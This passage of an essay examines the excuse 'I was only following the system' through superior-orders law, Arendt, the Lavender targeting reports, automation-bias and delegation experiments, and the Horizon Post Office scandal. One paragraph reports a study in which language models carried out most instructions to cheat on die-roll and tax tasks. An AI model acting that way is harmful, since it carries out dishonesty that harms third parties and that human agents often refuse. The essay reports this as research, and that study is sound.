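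Summers and Markusen (1992), in *Computers, Ethics, and Collective Violence*, drew the parallel with the Nazi period more directly. They argued that if psychologically normal professionals could take part in the Holocaust, other professionals could make "equally destructive contributions now, particularly if the effects are less apparent". Their examples included programmers who built missile guidance systems, and people whose conscientious keyboard work in South African banks and government offices helped to uphold apartheid.

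However, they observed that few computer professionals outside the military receive explicit orders, though people who ignore a superior's instructions may lose status or miss a promotion. Much of what they described is diffusion of responsibility. For example, an engineer at a nuclear weapons laboratory explained that he did not design the weapons and that people in physics did.

Summers and Markusen also discussed the argument that technicians should leave moral questions to elected leaders, which the writer Johnson had called the "guns for hire" doctrine. They replied that this argument ignores the expertise of the people directly involved in a project. Expertise is an important difference between programmers and soldiers, because a programmer often knows far more about a system than the manager who asked for it, while a private can say that his officer probably knew more about the situation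 than he did.

### Applying the tests to the benefits office

These writers wrote mostly about people who build systems. The clerk in the benefits office only uses one, and her excuse looks more like the soldier's.

| Test for superior orders | The clerk who followed the system |
|---|---|
| A legal duty to obey a superior | Her manager may have imposed one; the program cannot |
| No knowledge that the order was unlawful | She knows the rules but is wrong about the facts |
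| An order that is not manifestly unlawful | Most false flags look like true ones; a few are absurd |
| Whether moral choice was possible | She could refuse, at some cost to her career |
| A superior who is guilty of giving the order | Somebody chose the system; perhaps nobody chose this letter |

A duty to obey needs someone who can impose it. The International Criminal Court's judges first discussed Article 33 in the case of Al Hassan, who had served an armed group that governed Timbuktu. By considering the defence, they implicitly accepted that such a group could create an obligation to obey. In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German Foreign Office, says he thinks this is sensible, because people in such a hierarchy face punishment for disobedience whether or not other states recognise its laws. A program can't punish the clerk for ignoring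 its flags, so if she has a duty to act on them, it comes from her manager, who told her to send a letter for each one.

The manager's instruction was general, and he gave it without knowing that this claimant existed. The program then picked her out. So the clerk has two excuses, that the manager required the letters and that the program led her to believe this woman had hidden her wages. The comparison mostly fails because only the first is a plea of orders.

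The sailors who fired on the lifeboats knew that they were killing survivors. Their orders could have helped them only if they had believed that this was legal. The clerk knows that it is wrong to accuse an honest claimant, but she mistakenly believes that this one is dishonest. Lawyers call this a mistake of fact, which is a defence under Article 32 of the Rome Statute if it "negates the mental element required by the crime". She would not also have to show that she had a duty to obey or that the error was hard to see. In criminal law, someone who honestly believed a program's false output is therefore often better placed than a soldier who misunderstood the law.

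Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, distinguishes "guidance" orders from "coercive" orders. He argues that an order never justifies a crime but can sometimes excuse one, through a mistake of fact, a mistake of law or duress. Most system outputs are more like guidance than coercion, because they change what people believe, while any pressure to act on them comes from the office.

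All this assumes that the clerk believed the flag. Suppose instead that she notices it is false, because the wages come from a shipyard in another city and the claimant has been in hospital all year. She sends the letter anyway because her manager wants forty a day. She can no longer plead a mistake, only that she was told to do it. That puts her in much the same position as the soldier, and the same answer applies, that she knew it was wrong and could have refused. Either clerk could say "I was only following the system", so the words alone don't show whether she is honestly describing a mistake or excusing her obedience.

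The test of manifest unlawfulness is meant to deal with people who claim not to have noticed that an order was illegal. In the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the Jerusalem court described an illegality that would "fly like a black flag above the order given". The International Committee of the Red Cross teaches soldiers that they have a duty to disobey a plainly unlawful order. A soldier can usually apply this test to the order itself, because shooting prisoners is illegal whoever they are. A letter demanding repayment is proper if the claimant owes the money, but the clerk can't tell from the wording whether she does and would have to look at the file.

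Some outputs are obviously wrong without investigation, such as wages from a year before the claimant was born. A pattern of errors can also become obvious even when no single error is. The first time a claimant's payslips show that the system has confused two people with the same name, the clerk may reasonably treat it as an isolated mistake. By the tenth time, she has good reason to doubt every flag based on a name and a date of birth, even if the eleventh looks ordinary. A soldier who receives one unlawful order has no such pattern to learn from, so in this respect the law may ask too little of people who use a system every day.

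A clerk's fear of losing her job falls far short of the Rome Statute's definition of duress. But that definition is meant for crimes far worse than sending a wrongful letter, and it would be harsh to expect her to risk dismissal over every doubtful flag. The Tribunal's question about moral choice is more useful when asked about smaller acts. She might not have been able to stop the program, but perhaps she could have written "identity not confirmed" on the file. If the office forbade even that, much of the blame moves to whoever made the rule.

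The last test is whether a superior can be held responsible. When a court excuses a soldier under Article 33, the officer who chose the act can still stand trial for it. Excusing the clerk may leave nobody in that position, since the manager chose only a number of letters and the minister chose only a supplier. Philosophers of the "responsibility gap" ask whether a harm can have no responsible person behind it. The law of command responsibility suggests a partial answer. Under Article 28, a civilian superior is responsible for subordinates' crimes if he "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them and failed to act. A wrongful letter is not an international crime, but one can hold the manager to the same standard morally. If he read the vendor's warning about namesakes and kept the target at forty, he is to blame for the false accusations that followed, even though he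 chose none of them.

### Arendt on cogs and nobody

The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who reported on Eichmann's trial, considered a related excuse. Eichmann had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and his defence presented him as a small cog in a large machine. In her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, Arendt accepted that a political scientist may describe the members of a bureaucracy as cogs, since a bureaucracy depends on being able to replace any of them. But a court tries a person, and if he answers that he was only a cog, the judges can ask why he became one or remained one.

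She also disliked the word "obedience" for what officials do. She argued that children obey, but an adult who carries out a government's policy is supporting it, and no leader could do much without such support. On this view, a clerk who says that another clerk would have sent the letter is describing the office, not her own responsibility for sending it.

In *On Violence* (1970), Arendt seems to say nearly the opposite. She called bureaucracy "rule by nobody", a web of offices in which one cannot hold anyone responsible, and thought it might be the worst tyranny because no one is left to answer for what it does. Her two claims, like Weizenbaum's, are compatible if we separate moral responsibility from accountability. A subject of such a government may find no official who can explain or change a decision, even though many officials were at fault for helping to carry it out. The evicted claimant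 faces a small-scale version of rule by nobody, in which a program is one of the offices.

Arendt's reply to those who say they were only cogs, which is to ask why they remained cogs, works less well against someone who was sincerely mistaken. Eichmann knew that the trains were taking people to their deaths. The question is also fair to the clerk if she knew that the office accused honest people, but if she thought it was catching cheats, she can give that as her reason for staying.

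### Does the comparison exaggerate?

People who compare the excuse given for a benefits letter with the one given at Nuremberg usually say that they are comparing the form of the excuse and not equating the harms, though many others will find the comparison offensive. The same form of excuse is also used for minor wrongs, as when a child says that his brother made him do it.

The reply is partly right, but whether the excuse works also depends on how grave the act is. Courts reject a plea of orders most readily when the act is so terrible that anyone would recognise it as a crime. The negotiators of 1945 were also thinking of men at the top of a government, who could hardly claim to have superiors. Neither reason for rejecting the excuse applies to a junior clerk handling an ordinary-looking file. Someone who says that "Nuremberg settled this" is relying on cases in which the defendants had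 far more power and knowledge than the clerk. If the comparison condemns anyone in the ministry, a senior official who knew about the errors and blamed the software is a better candidate.

### Military targeting

Orders and program outputs are most closely linked in war, where a soldier may have a duty to attack the enemy and a program may help decide who the enemy is. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on a program called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that it scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said the army had approved its use after checking a sample and finding it right about nine times in ten. An officer who used it described spending about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike,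 mainly to confirm that the person was male.

The Israeli military denied that it used artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. The report and the denial conflict on the most important point, whether analysts formed their own judgement or merely approved the program's. Neither is conclusive, because the report relies on anonymous testimony and the denial relies on the word of an army at war.

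If the officers' account is accurate, an analyst could combine the clerk's two excuses. His commanders had ordered him to authorise strikes on militants, and the program had identified this man as one. An order to attack enemy fighters is lawful in itself, so the black flag test would have to apply to something else, perhaps an instruction to accept the list after checking only a person's sex. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one. A twenty-second check appears to fall far short of that, but a junior analyst might say he believed the targets had been properly checked before the list reached him.

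His mistake about the man would be a stronger defence. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An analyst who sincerely took a civilian for a militant did not know that he was targeting a civilian. A prosecutor could answer that the analyst knew the error rate. If one name in ten was wrong throughout a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and anybody who approved enough names could be nearly sure that some were civilians. But he would not know which ones. The Statute does not clearly settle whether being nearly certain that a group includes civilians counts as knowing that any particular member is one.

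The ruling in the Al Hassan case could matter to analysts who prepare lists but authorise nothing. The judges held that superior orders can excuse only someone who commits a crime, not someone who assists or contributes to it. Langmack objects that the drafters gave no sign of wanting this limit, and that it excludes people who may find an order especially hard to judge, such as a soldier who arranges logistics in a command centre far from the crime. An analyst at a screen is in a similar position. He could still plead a mistake of fact. To convict him of assisting, the prosecution would also have to show that he acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

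The commander's position is in some ways the most troubling, because the person who knew most about the error rate and decided that it was acceptable might be very hard to convict. According to *Duty of commanders*, a page in a guide to humanitarian law, a commander must do more than avoid flagrantly illegal orders, and his obligations extend to the grey areas of real operations. But Article 28 makes him answer for crimes that his forces commit. If every analyst made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for him to have prevented, however careless the arrangement was. A prosecutor could try to show that he committed the crime himself through innocent people, which Article 25 allows, but would then need to prove the commander's own intent and knowledge. The Statute does not affect a state's own responsibility under international law, so his government could still have to answer for the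 deaths.

Companies that supply armies with software are further from any order. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. That September, after the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, the company disabled some of the services the unit was using. The reports concerned surveillance and did not show that Microsoft had supplied Lavender. Microsoft could end a service without facing anything like the punishment a disobedient soldier risks, so a plea of orders would be of little use to it. Its defence would have to rely on what it did not know and how hard it had tried to find out.

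## Do people take less responsibility when a machine advises or decides?

Psychologists and economists have studied whether people act differently when an authority or a machine seems to be responsible for a decision. This is separate from the legal question of whether "I was only following the system" is a good excuse. In the best-known experiments the authority was a person, and researchers still disagree about what the results showed.

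### Obeying a person and obeying a robot

In the 1960s Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of memory. Each volunteer was told to shock another man whenever he failed to recall a word, starting at 15 volts and going up by 15 each time, to a maximum of 450. The other man was working for Milgram and the shocks were fake. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) reports that in the "baseline" version every volunteer went to at least 300 volts and 65% went all the way. But Milgram ran about 30 versions, and the share who reached 450 volts varied from none to nearly everyone. Across all versions, most people stopped before 450 volts.

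Milgram explained the obedience by what he called the agentic state, in which people stop directing their own behaviour and instead carry out an authority's orders, without feeling fully responsible for what they do (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*). This is close to Bandura's displacement of responsibility.

Haslam and Reicher think the volunteers carried on because they believed in the science. The experimenter had set phrases to use when a volunteer hesitated. "The experiment requires that you continue" usually worked, but volunteers typically refused when he told them they had no choice and must go on. Obedience also fell when Milgram moved the study from Yale to commercial premises. In Haslam and Reicher's view, the volunteers were "engaged followers" who had not given up their responsibility and might even be proud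 of what they had done. One told Milgram afterwards that he was happy to have been of service.

Grzyb and Dolinski defend Milgram's theory by arguing that volunteers may have rebelled when the experimenter said they had no choice because he was breaking his promise that they could leave at any time. Direct tests of the rival theory have had mixed results. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) put people through an online imitation of Milgram's procedure. They told some that they were helping neuroscience and others that they were helping social science, expecting more loyalty to the "harder" science. The neuroscience group went further in two studies, but a third did not repeat the result.

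Milgram's own figures on responsibility fit poorly with his theory. He asked volunteers afterwards to divide responsibility for the victim's suffering among the victim, the experimenter and themselves. Those who had refused to go on gave most of it to themselves, while those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that people may have felt less responsible while pressing the switches than they did afterwards. That is possible, but it would mean that nobody measured the feeling the theory relies on while they were pressing them.

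Grzyb and Dolinski also tried to make people feel more responsible from the start. They ran a shortened version of the experiment with 80 people, half of whom first taught the other man the material and so had some stake in his mistakes. Nine of these 40 refused to finish, compared with four of the 40 who only tested him. The difference was too small to rule out chance, though the experimenter had to give more prompts to those who had taught the man.

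The two theories make different predictions about machines. If people obey because they have handed their responsibility to an authority, they should obey a program less readily than a professor, since a program can't take responsibility for anything, unless they see it as representing someone who can. If people obey because they believe in the cause, it should matter little whether a person or a program gives the instruction. A clerk who wants to catch cheats would follow the program's flags eagerly, while one who thought the campaign unfair would look for reasons to ignore them.

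Grzyb and Dolinski mention a third explanation, that many volunteers were afraid of being rude to the experimenter's face. In versions where they could stop without confronting him, about 11% went to the end, compared with about 55% where they could not. If this explanation is right, a program on a screen should be easy to disobey, because a clerk can ignore it without being rude to anyone.

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* describes a study at SWPS University in Poland in which a robot took the experimenter's place. A control group took orders from a human. The news service Science in Poland explains that such studies may now go no further than the tenth button, marked 150 volts, and reports that two people in each group withdrew, so the robot did as well as the human. In other research at SWPS University, robots supervised people working on a set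 task. The university reports that 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human, and that people worked more slowly for the robot.

Neither result shows that people will obey a machine that has no human authority behind it. The volunteers were at a university for a study that professors had designed, so they could reasonably assume that the robot was relaying the professors' instructions. Similarly, the clerk in the benefits office knows that the flags come with her manager's approval. But those flags, like the output of many automated systems, are only advice.

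### Automation bias

People who take advice from a machine can go wrong in two ways. They make an *error of omission* when they miss a problem because the system did not report it, as when a clerk passes an obviously fraudulent claim that the program did not flag. They make an *error of commission* when they follow the system without checking it, or despite information that shows it is wrong, as when the clerk sends a letter accusing a claimant even though payslips in the file disprove the accusation.

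In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in a simulated flight task. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

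Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the right answer was on the same screen. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with about 84 for students without the aid. An office that looked only at the total would correctly conclude that the computer had reduced errors, but might never notice the new kinds of error that came with it.

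On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. Those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But the correlations were almost as strong for students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, so the results don't show whether the errors were linked to reduced responsibility or to trust. The students also answered these questions after the task, when some may have been looking to excuse a poor performance.

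Skitka used written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power station to test the role of trust. In each, a computer recommended one thing and the gauges another, and participants read how reliable each source was. They showed no general preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the flight task probably hadn't looked at the gauges, rather than having compared the two sources and chosen the computer. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and participants had no joystick task to distract them.

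In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs in which both partners had to watch the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of omission and commission as the individuals. Two people watching independently should have made considerably fewer, so each may have relied on the other, although one of them also had multiplication problems to do. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions made no difference, nor did adding the word "verify" to each instruction on the screen. Only explaining the two kinds of error beforehand helped, and it cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce errors of omission.

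If people make these mistakes partly because they do not feel answerable for the result, making them answerable should reduce the mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) and found that participants made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people have to answer for probably matters a good deal. If a manager asks a clerk only how many letters she has sent, the clerk has no added reason to open a file.

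Two other studies support this. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in a combat simulation. Students made more errors when the aid was 60% reliable than when it was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found that students and pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer mistakes. This second result is only a correlation, and careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable.

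### Asking a machine to cheat

People in the automation bias experiments made honest mistakes. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied whether people will also use a machine to do something they know is wrong.

Participants reported the results of ten die rolls shown on a computer screen. They earned one US cent for each point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone had the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and always reporting a six earned 60. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

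| Method | What a person had to do to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Enter a false number | About 95% |
| Writing rules for the program | State which false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
| Choosing examples to train it | Pick a set of past reports in which some or all were too high | About 50% |
| Setting a goal | Turn a dial away from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

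A second study had 801 participants. One group again had to report the rolls themselves, but everyone else could delegate instead. About half of those with the choice delegated, whichever method they were offered, and the honesty rates among them were almost the same as in the first study.

A participant who cheats by writing rules has to tell the program to report a three as a six, and she can hardly tell herself afterwards that she meant something else. With the dial, she asks only for more profit. The program then changes reports to raise the total, and she never has to name a false number. Köbis and colleagues call this plausible deniability. People dislike seeing themselves as dishonest or being seen that way by others, and a vague instruction lets them take the money while avoiding some of that discomfort.

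The manager in the benefits office has something like this dial. He would probably refuse to write an instruction to "accuse people without checking", but setting a target of forty letters a day can have the same result.

The 15% figure needs care because the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only one as honest, so people who chose at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. Some participants may have picked a middle setting as a sensible compromise without thinking of it as a lie. Köbis and colleagues partly answer this worry, because their main findings also held when they analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% when people had to write explicit rules, and deniability does not explain the fall. Participants also could not gain more than 25 cents by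 cheating, and their cheating had no obvious victim.

Two further studies used language models and instructions in ordinary English. In one, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine to do the die-roll task. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans to. The other study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans to declare 85.0%.

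Most of the dishonesty in the first two studies therefore seems to come from the kind of instruction people could give, and little from the fact that a machine received it. People might be just as dishonest through a human subordinate who accepts vague targets. But when Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent based on its past reports, participants were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

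Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. An explicit ban at the end of the prompt reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may behave differently. The human refusals matter whatever the model, because a manager who gives a clerk an improper instruction faces a fair chance that she will refuse. If he replaces her with a program that does as it is told, more wrongdoing results even if he feels as responsible as before.

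A machine can also suggest cheating. For *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), 395 people wrote advice for a die-roll game, and a language model produced more. Another 1,572 people read advice encouraging either honesty or lying, then played the game for money. Advice to lie made people lie more, and the effect was about the same whether a person or the model had written it, even when readers knew which.

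### Officials, judges and shared decisions

Other research suggests that people may not shed more responsibility when they share a decision with a machine than with another person. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had two decision makers jointly choose how to divide money between themselves and others, with a computer sometimes replacing one of the two. People said they felt no less responsible or guilty with a computer as their partner than with another person, and their choices hardly differed. Sharing a decision with either may still weaken responsibility.

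Delegation can even improve behaviour. In a collective risk game, members of a group contribute to a common fund, and all risk losing what they kept if the fund falls short. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people acted more in the group's interest when artificial agents played for them, possibly because people who delegate must commit to a plan in advance and cannot back out when others give too little. Delegation seems to do most harm when people can gain from it without telling the machine how to get that gain.

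In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) describe three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This would be worrying in officials, because the advice would give them an excuse for a conclusion they already favoured, but the third experiment, with civil servants, did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits had made these officials more cautious.

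Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied a Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The law changed their decisions only a little, and over time they drifted back to their old habits. This suggests that the judges were not eager to let a computer decide for them.

Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that Kentucky judges were more lenient when a defendant's score came with an explicit recommendation of lenient bail than the score alone would explain. Albright interprets this as the recommendation protecting judges' reputations, since a judge can point to it if a released defendant goes on to commit a violent crime. If so, the judges were using the recommendation as cover, whether or not they believed it. They also used it to release people they might otherwise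 have detained, so the excuse "I was only following the system" can sometimes make officials more willing to take risks, and the results aren't always worse.

Evidence that people feel less responsible when they work with current AI is weaker. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a 2026 experiment, 300 people read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, their average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and their rating of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76. Ratings of the human's sense of control also fell, from 5.07 to 3.32. But the scenarios described how much authority the human had, so the lower ratings may only show that people understood the descriptions. A person who has less control is usually right to claim less responsibility. To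 show that AI gives people a false excuse, an experiment would have to keep their real control the same and change only how much the machine seemed to decide.

### Less responsibility, or too much trust?

The best-supported effect is automation bias in monitoring tasks, though much of the evidence comes from students in simulators. Misplaced trust explains part of the bias, because people who think an aid makes them more accurate also make more mistakes by following it. But trust cannot be the whole explanation, because the students in the flight task thought the aid was less reliable than it was. People also make fewer of these mistakes when they expect to have to explain themselves. This suggests they could have made fewer all along, and that at least part of the problem is that they were not trying hard enough to check.

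The cheating experiments do not depend on misplaced trust, since participants can know what they rolled and still ask for more money than the roll earned. The experiments are good evidence that people will let a machine do a wrong they would not do in person, provided they can leave the details vague, but weaker evidence that people feel less responsible for it. Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions at the end of their studies and found no clear pattern, so participants may have felt just as responsible and just been glad not to spell out what they wanted.

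The least certain point is whether people feel less responsible because of the machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel found no such change, and Milgram's obedient volunteers still accepted a large share of the responsibility. What people report about themselves is not very reliable, since the students in Darley and Latané's experiment also denied that other listeners had affected them. Behaviour is easier to measure, and the experiments on it give more reason to worry about the benefits office. The clerk may stop opening files because the program is usually right, and her manager may set a target whose consequences he would never put in writing, even if both would say they take full responsibility for their work.

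## How did officials come to defer to systems that were wrong?

The benefits office is invented, but governments have run real ones like it. Judges and public inquiries have examined three cases in detail: the Post Office's accounting software in Britain, a scheme for recovering welfare payments in Australia, and a fraud-detection program in Michigan. They had memos, emails and sworn evidence, so their findings show how officials behaved over several years when there were signs that the system was wrong, which the experiments could not show.

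### Horizon

Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of Britain's post offices. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu had developed, in their branches. Sub-postmasters regularly counted the cash in the branch and compared it with Horizon's figure. If the branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office told them to make up the shortfall. Their contract made them liable only for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office treated any unexplained shortfall as their fault.

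A software fault in Horizon could create a false shortfall in a branch's accounts. In one case that came to light in 2015, a screen froze while a sub-postmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Each extra press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again, until Horizon showed £32,000 and the branch appeared to have lost £24,000.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, was following the helpline's instructions when a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled. She could not keep trading unless she signed off the accounts, so she signed them knowing they did not balance. A Post Office investigator reported finding no evidence of theft. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, and dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting.

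About 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Some 236 went to prison. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published its first volume in July 2025. Its *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes harm to sub-postmasters ranging from having to repay small sums to being wrongly imprisoned. At least 59 people told the Inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, according to the NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*.

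Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors, but the Post Office's investigators and lawyers, who brought most of the prosecutions themselves, rarely asked to see it. On this description, the accusations came only from people who did not know about the faults.

The documents show the split was less complete than that. In 2010 staff from both organisations met to discuss a fault that had unbalanced the accounts of about 40 branches. They warned in their notes that it could affect court cases where branches disputed Horizon's figures. Soon afterwards a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, had given evidence about Horizon for the prosecution, but the jury never heard about the fault.

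The same year, a Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report giving reasons for confidence in Horizon. He considered an independent review but advised against it. He wrote that the Post Office would have to disclose any review to the courts, and that if people thought the Post Office doubted its own system, it would have to stop all its prosecutions and past convictions would come into question. Ismay later told the Inquiry that his superior had asked him for the reasons to be reassured, not for a balanced assessment.

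In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm that worked for the Post Office, advised it that Jenkins had breached his duty as an expert witness by not telling courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting on Horizon evidence and had lawyers review past cases. But it did not give Clarke's advice to the people convicted in its prosecutions, whose lawyers first saw it in 2020. Meanwhile, it spent heavily fighting a civil claim by more than 500 sub-postmasters. Mr Justice Fraser decided the technical part of that case in December 2019 and found that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely robust. He compared the Post Office's insistence that the system was sound to maintaining that the earth is flat.

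Several people could have stopped or slowed the prosecutions. Fujitsu could have told the courts about its error log. A prosecutor could have asked for it, or asked why so many sub-postmasters with clean records were being accused of theft at about the same time. The Post Office's directors could have ordered the review that Ismay advised against, and so could ministers, since the government owned the company.

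Most of them have since explained their conduct by pointing to what they were told. Jenkins told the Inquiry that nobody had explained an expert witness's duties to him. Paula Vennells, the chief executive from 2012 to 2019, said that she had been too trusting. Governments have pointed out that the Post Office runs its own affairs. Each explanation may contain some truth, but together they are troubling, because the engineer relied on the lawyers to say what they needed, the lawyers relied on the engineer to volunteer anything important, and the chief executive relied on both.

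Williams found that Fujitsu employees knew Horizon had bugs and that Post Office staff knew or should have known, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that its data were always accurate. When the volume came out, the Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, apologised without reservation and said that "lots of people made choices over two decades" (Post Office, 2025). That is probably true, and it is better than blaming the computer, but it doesn't identify any of the choices.

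The Inquiry's remaining report has the task of naming them, but people must first be given the chance to answer proposed criticism. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reports that this stage was due to last until at least the end of August 2026 and perhaps into the autumn. The police are waiting for the report before they recommend charges. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that by May 2026 they had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028. Their commander warned that without more money this could take up to five years longer.

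Redress for the victims has been slow, but faster than the assignment of blame. A 2024 Act of Parliament has quashed 611 convictions, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026), and three schemes had paid out about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026. Fujitsu has acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing when a parliamentary committee reviewed the schemes that year.

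### The presumption that a computer works

Horizon's figures might have been challenged more in court if English law had not favoured them. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had made computer evidence inadmissible unless the side relying on it could show that the computer was operating properly. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999, as post offices were starting to use Horizon. The courts then applied a common law rule instead. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), describes this as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

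A defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer was working correctly, but she needs evidence. A sub-postmaster had a screen, a printer and a helpline. Fujitsu held the error log, and she could hardly ask for it if she did not know it existed. Without evidence, saying that the computer must be wrong was not enough.

The presumption also sounds more reasonable than it is, because most computer records are correct. Suppose that in one month, out of 10,000 branches, ten sub-postmasters steal and faults produce false shortfalls at ten other branches. Horizon's records are correct for 99.9% of branches. But the Post Office investigates only the 20 branches with shortfalls, so half of the sub-postmasters it investigates are innocent. A court that presumes a record is correct because of Horizon's overall accuracy overlooks how the prosecutor chose the cases.

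Stephen Mason, a barrister, came across the presumption while representing a bank customer, Mr Job, against Halifax. The bank's lawyers raised it in their closing speech. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, Mason (2025) writes that he has been trying since 2010 to show that it is false. He credits James Christie with showing that the Law Commission has "a great deal to answer for" in recommending the repeal.

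Ministers of both main parties have resisted changing the rule. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Baroness Kidron quotes one Conservative and one Labour minister, who objected in nearly the same words that almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence, so a change would delay prosecutions. The objection carries weight against requiring proof about every mobile phone and cash till, but much less against requiring it when the case depends on one system's output and the defendant disputes that output, as in Hamilton's and Misra's cases.

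In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. Prosecutors would have had to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that the hardware and software were reliable, according to the explanatory statement in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The law reform charity JUSTICE, in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), supported the idea and argued that it would matter more as AI-generated material reached the courts.

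When the Lords returned to the subject on 10 March, the government was offering a change to the rules of criminal procedure instead. Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how an accused person would make her case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. In the same debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish complained that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an older accounting program that ran from floppy disks. The Post Office had at first said it held no information about Capture, and in his view it was still arguing that the computer could not be wrong.

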